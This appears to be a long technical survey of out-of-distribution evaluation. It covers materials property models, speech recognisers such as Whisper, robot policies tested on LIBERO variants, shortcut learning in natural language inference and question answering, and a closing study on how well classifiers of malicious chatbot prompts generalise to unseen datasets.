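### Leaving out elements and crystal structures

With computed properties of materials, the relation between input and answer is fixed, because the same quantum-mechanical calculation on the same arrangement of atoms gives the same energy. The main concern, rather than concept shift, is therefore whether the model has trained on anything similar to the test materials.

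*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests of models that predict formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when elements combine into a material. The tests used three databases with between 76,000 and about a million entries. For each test, the researchers removed one group of materials from the training data and tested on that group. A group might be all materials with a given element, with any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or with a given type of crystal symmetry.

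They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the calculated energy, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average energy in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Most tests were easy. On one database, ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of connected atoms, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and XGBoost did so for 68%. Tests that left out a type of symmetry were easier still. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every test that left out a space group, a narrow class of symmetry. Li and colleagues point out that a slight distortion of a cubic crystal can put it in a different class, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves many similar crystals in the training data.

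The main failures involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of materials containing hydrogen or oxygen. Its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values, so they could help rank materials even though the energies were wrong.

### Interpolation that looks like extrapolation

To explain these results, Li and colleagues checked whether each test material lay among the training materials, in four steps:

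1. Describe each material by the list of numbers that the trained model uses to represent it, or by the chemical and structural measurements given to a tree-based model.
2. Compress these lists to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Estimate how densely the training materials fill the area around each test material.
4. Count a test material as outside the training domain if the density is below 0.001.

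Predicting for materials inside the domain is interpolation, and predicting for those outside it is extrapolation.

| Materials left out of training | Share inside the training domain |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more different elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 on the few materials inside the domain and close to 0 on the rest.

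Merchant, Batzner and colleagues presented success on the test of materials with five or more elements as an ability that emerged in large deep-learning models. Later work disputed this, finding that simple tree-based models could also succeed. Because 92% of the test materials lie inside the training domain, good results mainly show that models can interpolate.

Whether a test requires extrapolation also depends on how the model represents its inputs. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals, did well on random splits but performed worst of the models on most left-out elements. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats an element's name as an arbitrary token. The tree-based models and ALIGNN receive properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so they can relate an element missing from the training data to its neighbours. Leaving out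 magnesium may therefore require LLM-Prop to extrapolate but the other models only to interpolate.

The check is approximate, because reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, the threshold of 0.001 could have been set differently, and some materials in dense areas still had large errors. But errors fell on average as density rose, which is enough to distinguish easy tests from hard ones.

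### When more data makes predictions worse

Li and colleagues found that adding training data reduced error on some tests but increased it on others. On the test with five or more elements, error fell with every increase. When they left out fluorine, going from 100 to 100,000 training materials made already poor predictions worse. For hydrogen in the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million multiplied the average error by five, even as error on in-distribution materials kept falling.

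Longer training had a similar effect. When XGBoost was trained on materials without fluorine, its error on fluorine materials fell for about 20 rounds and then rose. Li and colleagues suggest that models overfit to the kinds of material they train on. After training on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials, ALIGNN's errors on materials containing hydrogen were centred near zero, but with more training data it overestimated by increasing amounts.

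Testing only on materials with many elements would suggest that more data improves generalisation to new chemistry, while testing only on fluorine would suggest the opposite. But the added data never included the missing element, so these results are not evidence against collecting more varied data.

OOD prediction also remains difficult for molecules. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 150 combinations of model and task, and even the best model's average error was three times as large on OOD molecules as on ID ones. Chemical foundation models did not extrapolate strongly, but models with more built-in assumptions about chemistry could do well on simple properties. The size of the error does not show how far the test molecules lie from the training data, either in *BOOM* or in the WILDS molecule dataset, which holds out whole scaffolds. A density check like the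 one for materials would help to interpret both.

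## Speech recognition and robot manipulation: high scores on one standard test

For years, speech researchers compared their models on one collection of audiobook recordings, and robotics researchers came to rely similarly on one set of simulated tasks. In both fields, the training data closely resembled the test data, and models reached almost perfect scores that poorly predicted how they would do on other recordings or in other scenes.

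### Word error rate and LibriSpeech

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER), which compares its transcript with a reference transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Here S is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "turn of the kitchen light please", it has got one word wrong and added one. The reference has five words, so the WER is 40%. Because added words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%.

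WER also counts harmless differences as errors, such as "Mr" for "mister". Testers therefore standardise spelling and remove punctuation and filler words before comparing transcripts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that this could halve the WER on some datasets.

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of people reading books aloud. In 2015, a system called Deep Speech 2 reached a word error rate (WER) of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's "clean" test set, slightly below the 5.8% that the system's developers measured for people. Later models reached 1.4%, although the developers had suspected that there was little room left for improvement on clean read speech.

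These scores support the claim that models could transcribe clearly read English audiobooks at least as accurately as people. Radford and colleagues argue that the scores don't support a broader comparison, because only the models had trained on LibriSpeech. The test therefore measured in-distribution performance for the models and out-of-distribution performance for the people.

### Whisper on thirteen other test sets

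Radford and colleagues introduced Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed internet audio. They compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to transcribe using LibriSpeech. Both had a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on the clean LibriSpeech test. The table gives their WER, in per cent, on some of the other 13 test sets.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
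| LibriSpeech, noisier audiobooks | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| European Parliament speeches | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Interviews in African American English | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Whisper had high effective robustness, meaning that it did much better on other recordings than expected from its LibriSpeech score. Its smallest version had a word error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on other recordings.

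Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in design and size as well as training data, so this comparison can't show how much the data mattered. Radford and colleagues also trained one size of Whisper on samples of the web audio. Average WER over 12 English datasets was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 14.4% with 13,621 hours, 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with the full collection. The smallest sample was more varied than LibriSpeech and over three times as large, but the model trained on it did about as badly as wav2vec 2.0 had on a similar group of tests, so varied data helped only in large amounts.

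Two of Radford and colleagues' choices may have favoured Whisper. They wrote their rules for standardising transcripts partly by looking for cases where WER had penalised Whisper unfairly, and they removed overlaps between training and test transcripts only for the TED talks, the dataset they thought most at risk. Neither choice seems likely to explain such a large difference on so many kinds of recording.

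### Where recognisers stand in 2026

Researchers now usually report an average over several test sets. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by their average WER on eight sets of short English recordings, two of them from LibriSpeech. In March 2026 the best of 86 systems averaged 5.42%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports that by November the best systems had reached about 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

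Some kinds of speech remain much harder to recognise. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and Whisper, on the WildASR benchmark. On English speech, the word error rate (WER) was 2.2% to 6.8% for non-native accents and no more than 2.9% for older adults, but 18.2% to 29.4% for children. On utterances of fewer than six words it was 38.7% to 73.9%, partly because one mistake in a two-word command is a WER of 50%. People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was intelligible.

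The same disturbance can affect recognition of some kinds of speech much more than others. When Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between fragments of English speech, the average word error rate (WER) rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on read sentences and from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversation. Synthetic speech was also a poor substitute for real recordings, with Whisper's WER at 3.7% on a synthetic child's voice and 21.7% on real children.

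Spontaneous speech is harder to recognise in other languages too. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube and compares the results with scores on FLEURS, a set of read sentences. For Malay, the lowest WER was 3.9% on FLEURS and 25.2% on the YouTube recordings. For accented English from YouTube, the lowest WER ranged from 7.0% for Indian English to 23.7% for Scottish English. The benchmark doesn't include a standard accent for comparison, so these figures can't separate the effect of accent from that of recording conditions.

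Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied whether newer recognisers handle accents more equally. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, and measured the gap in WER between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points. It shrank significantly over time on only two datasets, and on one of those it grew again in the latest releases.

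With only 16 systems, a real but modest improvement could easily miss statistical significance. Picking the worst accent after seeing the results also makes the gap look larger. But some of the reversals were large. Meta's MMS, which was built to cover over 1,000 languages, had a WER 65 points higher on one accent than an earlier version of Whisper. Developers may not notice such failures, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports accounted for accents.

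Public test sets have also become less trustworthy. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), from the voice-AI company Hume AI, ran four checks for signs that 11 leading speech recognisers had been tuned to such test sets, and most of the models failed at least one. One check used European Parliament recordings with incorrect official transcripts, to see whether models would reproduce the errors. Another silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether models would write them anyway.

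Many speech recognisers now contain a language model, and *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) found much of LibriSpeech's test text in public collections used to train language models. In its experiments, training on this text made models assign higher probabilities to the test sentences but changed error rates only slightly. Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard has since added private recordings, which the company's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* presents as a defence against tuning models to the public ones.

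On Hume AI's private recordings, the ten best of 40 systems had a WER of 4.4–7.0% for native English speakers and 6.6–13.0% for speakers of second-language varieties such as Indian and Nigerian English. These error rates are far lower than those of the 2022 LibriSpeech-trained models on unfamiliar recordings, though the tests differ. Much of the improvement came from broader training data, but testing a wider range of speakers showed that second-language speakers had benefited least.

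### How LIBERO trains and tests a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot arm. At each moment it receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the bowl and place it on the stove", and outputs the arm's next movement. Developers train it on demonstrations of complete tasks.

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a simulated benchmark for lifelong learning, in which a robot uses what it has learned from earlier tasks to learn new ones. VLA developers instead train a model on demonstrations of the benchmark's four suites of ten tasks and report how often it completes those same tasks.

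Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out what changes between training and test. They write a task as an instruction l, a test for success G, and an environment

e = (W, O, R₀),

where W is the visual setting, O the set of objects and R₀ their starting positions. Between training and test, only R₀ changes, and by amounts too small to see. A score above 90% therefore supports the claim that a model can repeat the tasks it trained on when everything is almost exactly where it was before. It can't show whether the model would find a bowl that someone had moved.

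### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time and tested ten models without retraining them. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten, calculated from the paper's results, and the success rates of two. On the unchanged tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time and π0 94.2%.

| What changed | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
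|---|---|---|---|
| Position or angle of the outside camera | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout of the objects | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

The averages give extra weight to one design, because four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA. Some models have a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the camera test does not alter. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the outside camera moved.

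The layout result combines two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm to several models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Zhou and colleagues found an even larger effect from moving the target when they tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. Once the target had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, and the arm often reached for the object's old position. π0.5 could handle shifts of up to about 0.4 units. On one suite it still succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, while the other two models scored zero.

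Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, the result would be

s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀.

If two changes affected a robot independently, and its success rate fell from 97% to 80% with one and to 70% with the other, it would succeed about 58% of the time with both. Fei and colleagues use an equivalent condition, stated in terms of covariance, and found that pairs of changes consistently lowered success rates more than it predicts. Tests of one change at a time may therefore underestimate how often a robot would fail when several conditions change at once.

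### Whether the models used the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less than most other changes, which could mean that the models handled varied wording well or that their actions depended little on the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the suite of tasks with different objects, and fell substantially only on the suite of long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and OpenVLA-OFT tended to reach for the original object.

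When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. It also made the grasping motion when the salad dressing was not there.

Ordinary training rewards models for relying on this kind of spurious correlation. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the instruction adds no information, and a model can ignore it without losing accuracy. But Fei and colleagues say that models tend to ignore instructions "completely", which is too strong as a claim about all ten models. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 50 points and π0's by 33, whereas it would not have affected a model that ignored them entirely.

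### Retraining and newer models

Fei and colleagues tested whether broader training would help by generating more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with the same kinds of change and training OpenVLA-OFT further on them. On their full benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the improvement came from camera changes, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a different starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so training on a kind of change did not guarantee that the model could handle it. The demonstrations came from the same automated process as the test, so the camera result is weak evidence about other kinds of change.

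Models from 2026 do better than Fei and colleagues' ten, which scored between 15.6% and 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 96.75% of the original LIBERO trials and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks without training on the altered versions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a model that also predicts how the scene will change, 2.1 points above π0.5. When the arm started in a different pose, this model succeeded 96.2% of the time, while no model in the 2025 study exceeded 46.2%. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain a weakness.

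A high LIBERO-Plus score doesn't show whether a model follows instructions, because the benchmark rewords instructions without changing the goal. LIBERO-PRO does change the goal, and the original three models almost always failed when the goal changed. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO procedure with a newer model and reports results separately for each kind of change, with 200 trials per kind in each suite. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

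All these LIBERO results come from a simulator, which can change one thing at a time and repeat a task thousands of times. They don't show how often a physical robot would fail. A model trained on demonstrations from many real kitchens might cope better with a moved bowl than one trained on LIBERO's few scenes. But a real kitchen usually differs from the training data in lighting, camera position and layout all at once, and the paired tests suggest that such combinations are especially damaging. Finding out would take trials on real robots in places absent from their training data, with goals the robots can't infer from the scene alone.

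## Natural language inference: comparing seven shifted test sets

Language models can score well on a task without using all the information it is supposed to require, much as some robot models completed their tasks without using the instruction. Researchers have documented this in detail for natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

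Most training data for this task come from two large datasets. SNLI has 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, and MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing.

### Tests of word overlap

The example above also fits the much simpler rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The rule gives the same answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", where it is wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. A model that follows the rule is right on 89% of these pairs, so standard training does little to replace it with a better one.

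To find out whether models had learned the rule, they built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It covers three versions of the rule, each narrower than the last:

- The hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
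- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

The rule gives the right answer for only half of HANS. Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on that half and mostly scored below 10% on the other. The strongest, BERT, scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. On a sample of HANS, paid workers averaged 76% and linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves, so the rule does not explain their mistakes.

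Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data removed most of the failures. But when McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the added data, BERT handled some of them and scored 0% on others. A high HANS score after such training may therefore reflect familiarity with the templates.

ID accuracy does not predict these failures. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

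*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests a similar weakness in recognising paraphrases. It contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A BERT model trained on pairs of Quora questions scored over 90% on other Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about the same. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy to 85%.

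### Wider collections of text

Many studies still rely on one or two such tests. For instance, *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) tests its MNLI-trained models only on HANS and SNLI. Two earlier projects tried to cover more.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has 15 out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for eight tasks, including inference, sentiment and grammar. Scores were about 20% lower on average on the OOD sets than on in-distribution (ID) data. The best model's score fell from 89.2 to 74.6, and no model was best on every task. People who had seen instructions and examples from the ID data also scored lower on the OOD sets, 80.1 compared with 87.1, so part of the models' loss may come from harder or differently labelled examples. On most tasks, models with higher ID scores also had higher OOD scores, but on one paraphrase dataset they tended to have lower ones.

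*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets across five tasks. The researchers thought earlier tests were too easy, so they chose out-of-distribution sets that differ clearly from the training data and cause large drops in performance. A model that scored 89.4% on MNLI scored 36.2% on ANLI, whose makers asked people to write hypotheses that would fool existing models. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. None of five robustness methods raised the ANLI score by as much as half a point, and none improved significantly on ordinary fine-tuning across the benchmark.

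In BOSS, as models' in-distribution accuracy on natural language inference improved, their out-of-distribution accuracy often fell at first and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability become better at exploiting word overlap, while stronger ones learn the actual task. In one test of toxic-comment detection, out-of-distribution accuracy fell throughout as in-distribution accuracy rose.

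### Do good results on one test set carry over to another?

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) compares OOD scores with one another, whereas GLUE-X and BOSS mainly compare them with ID scores. The researchers fine-tuned OPT language models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They removed all neutral pairs and turned each remaining example into a question to answer with "Yes" for entailment or "No" otherwise. They then tested each model on seven other datasets at several checkpoints during training.

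The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. It uses the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy.

| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of English | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
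| RTE | General entailment | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Misleading word overlap | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Hypotheses written to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | Reordered words | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B appears to generalise well when tested only on MNLI, and not at all when tested only on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. Which of the two models does better also depends on the test. OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS, though their in-distribution scores differ by only two points.

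### Removing the effect of ID accuracy

A simple correlation between two OOD scores would be misleading, because a model that is getting better at inference in general will tend to improve on both. Boglioni and colleagues therefore use a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that ID accuracy predicts. Let s_t be the model's ID accuracy at checkpoint t, and s_t^A its accuracy on test set A. The calculation has three steps:

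1. Fit a curve f_A that predicts accuracy on A from ID accuracy, and a curve f_B that does the same for B.
2. At each checkpoint, subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual, e_t^A = s_t^A − f_A(s_t), and likewise for B.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of residuals, ρ = corr(e^A, e^B).

The residual resembles effective robustness in the ImageNet tests, but its baseline comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many different models.

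An invented example with four checkpoints shows why the adjustment matters. The best-fitting straight lines are 25 + 0.5s for A and 28 + 0.4s for B.

| Checkpoint | ID | A | A predicted | A residual | B | B predicted | B residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 61 | 56 | +5 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

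The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.66, which suggests that progress on one test goes with progress on the other. The residuals each average zero, so their correlation is

ρ = [(2)(−3) + (−2)(5) + (−2)(−1) + (2)(−1)] / √(16 × 36) = −16/24 ≈ −0.67.

Once ID accuracy is taken into account, the checkpoints that do better than expected on A tend to do worse than expected on B.

In the real data, two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no systematic difference. The researchers mainly fitted flexible curves, which can follow a V-shaped relation like the one in BOSS, but straight lines gave similar results. They conclude that claims about generalisation need several OOD test sets.

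An earlier study, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), compared how models rank on test sets that require them to combine familiar words or commands in new ways. Even two ways of splitting the same dataset could produce almost unrelated rankings, with an agreement of 0.02 in one case.

### How much the correlations show

The accuracy table alone is good evidence that one test set is not enough. The changing signs of the correlations are harder to interpret, because several models had hardly generalised. After training on 128 examples, OPT models of every size scored between 46% and 53% on PAWS, ANLI and WNLI. When accuracy stays near chance, the residuals may reflect noise or a drift towards answering "Yes". Such a drift raises accuracy on a test set where most answers are "Yes" and lowers it on one where most are "No", so the two could be negatively correlated without any change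 in the model's ability.

Neighbouring checkpoints are also similar to one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent checkpoints would. With only three training runs, fairly strong positive or negative correlations could arise by chance.

Partial correlations also measure something narrower than most developers need to know. They show whether checkpoints of one model that do better on A than their ID accuracy predicts also do so on B. A developer choosing between different models can also use ID accuracy, and may not care why a good score on one test predicts a good score on another.

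Training on so few examples also limits the results. After training on 128 MNLI examples, OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on MNLI, compared with 75.1% for the smaller 7B model, so it had barely learned the task. OPT's OOD accuracy also swung widely during training, while OLMo2's was steadier. Models trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, or models much larger than 32 billion parameters, might behave differently. Boglioni and colleagues say they studied only inference because other tasks lack dedicated OOD test sets. But GLUE-X and BOSS offer test sets for other tasks, so researchers could repeat the analysis there.

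They also could not establish whether the pretraining data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets, because most of their checks were inconclusive, but they found no sign that the models had memorised the tests outright. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, later searched OLMo2's pretraining data for text from two of the datasets. They found the premises of 72% of items in the first round of ANLI and 21% in MNLI, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses in either. OLMo2 had therefore trained on many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI, but probably on few complete test items. The search only matched exact short samples of each text, so it would have missed reworded copies.

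Even the in-distribution score measures more than inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses without the premises, and it chose the correct label out of three 54.3% of the time. They also found that current language models can exploit similar cues.

### Whether OOD scores reveal known shortcuts

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined whether a good OOD score shows that a model avoids shortcuts. They tested ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for answering questions by picking out words from a passage, and measured their reliance on five known shortcuts. One is to choose an answer close to words that also appear in the question. Another is to choose the first entity of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "who".

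For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. The relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second measures reliance on the shortcut. They ranked the models by this measure and by their scores on SQuAD and five OOD datasets. The second column below gives the agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's τ), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the last column, they trained a new model on each dataset and measured its average drop on SQuAD when shortcuts did not work.

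| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking | Drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports slightly higher agreement for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, which does not change the order. The NaturalQuestions ranking agreed with the shortcut measure on only about 55% of pairs of models, barely above chance, while the ID test ranking agreed on 85%. A T5 model ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, although its average drop was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the model that relied on shortcuts least.

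Agreement is clearly low for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, but the differences among the other four are not clear. Ten models form only 45 pairs, so the gap between NewsQA and SQuAD is about one pair. The comparison also favours SQuAD, because the shortcut measure uses the same questions as the ID score.

Štefánik and colleagues think some OOD tests fail to reveal shortcuts partly because the same shortcuts work on them. Models trained on each of the other datasets also relied on some of SQuAD's shortcuts. The large drops for models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA are weaker evidence than they seem, because SQuAD is unfamiliar to those models and the questions that shortcuts cannot solve may be harder. Even if models learn shortcuts from a dataset, it can still be good for detecting them, since TriviaQA had the highest agreement with the shortcut ranking.

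NaturalQuestions can also be a useful test despite its low agreement. Its passages, like SearchQA's, are in unusual formats, and the researchers suspect that scores on both test sets mainly reflect how well a model handles those formats. A developer whose users supply similar text would want to know that, but would need another test to find out whether the model relies on shortcuts.

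## General-purpose language models: testing when the training data is unknown

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search OLMo2's pretraining data for ANLI's passages because that data is public. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 do not publish their training data, so outsiders can examine only the test data.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean for a language model

Publishing the data would not fully solve the problem, because language models train in stages, each with its own distribution. They usually learn first to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then to imitate example answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, they get a reward when their output passes a check, such as whether the final answer is correct. A model can therefore be given a new task on a familiar kind of input. For example, a contract may resemble thousands of documents from the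 first stage, while no stage includes the task of spotting a missing clause. This seldom came up with ImageNet classifiers, which had only one task.

A test item can also be absent from the training data without being very different from it. A model that has trained on a maths problem hardly needs to generalise to solve the same problem with changed numbers. And a test can stop being new once developers train later models on similar material, as may have happened with ImageNet-C.

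Testers therefore define the shift relative to something they know. They can train a small classifier on a language model's internal features and control the classifier's training data, or train the model further and measure how far each test problem is from the new data. They can also use tasks from recent work, which the model is unlikely to have seen in the same form. None of these approaches shows what the model learned earlier.

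### Holding out whole datasets

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to catch malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined how well such classifiers handle prompts from an unfamiliar source. The study used 105,034 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the numbers in its last layer at the end of the prompt. Fomin then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to separate malicious from benign prompts.

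The main measure is the AUC. If s is the classifier's score, and we draw one malicious and one benign prompt at random, then

AUC = P(s(malicious) > s(benign)),

with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled data at random into, for example, five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, much as DomainBed does with image domains. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

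Six of the datasets have official test sets, so their accuracy can be compared with and without training on the same source.

| Dataset | Malicious | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

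The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little. But false alarms on Enron's business emails rose from fewer than one in a hundred to about one in six.

One likely reason is that each dataset tends to have its own format, such as emails or the output of software tools, which can identify where a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained only to name a prompt's source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time.

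After Fomin merged two near-identical datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. A classifier that correctly identified every prompt's source and gave the more common label for that source would be right on about 90% of all the prompts without detecting any malice. This shortcut works under random splitting, because every source in the test set is also in the training data, but not when the whole test source is left out of training.

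Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where knowing the source helps less. The datasets may define "malicious" differently, which would be concept shift, or a held-out dataset may contain kinds of request that the others lack.

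The size of the fall in AUC is also uncertain. AUC requires both malicious and benign prompts, so it cannot be calculated separately for 11 of the 17 datasets. Fomin instead calculated it from all the held-out scores together, which came from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier gives higher scores to everything, some benign prompts will score above malicious prompts from other datasets, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The accuracies in the table avoid this problem, but they depend on a fixed threshold.

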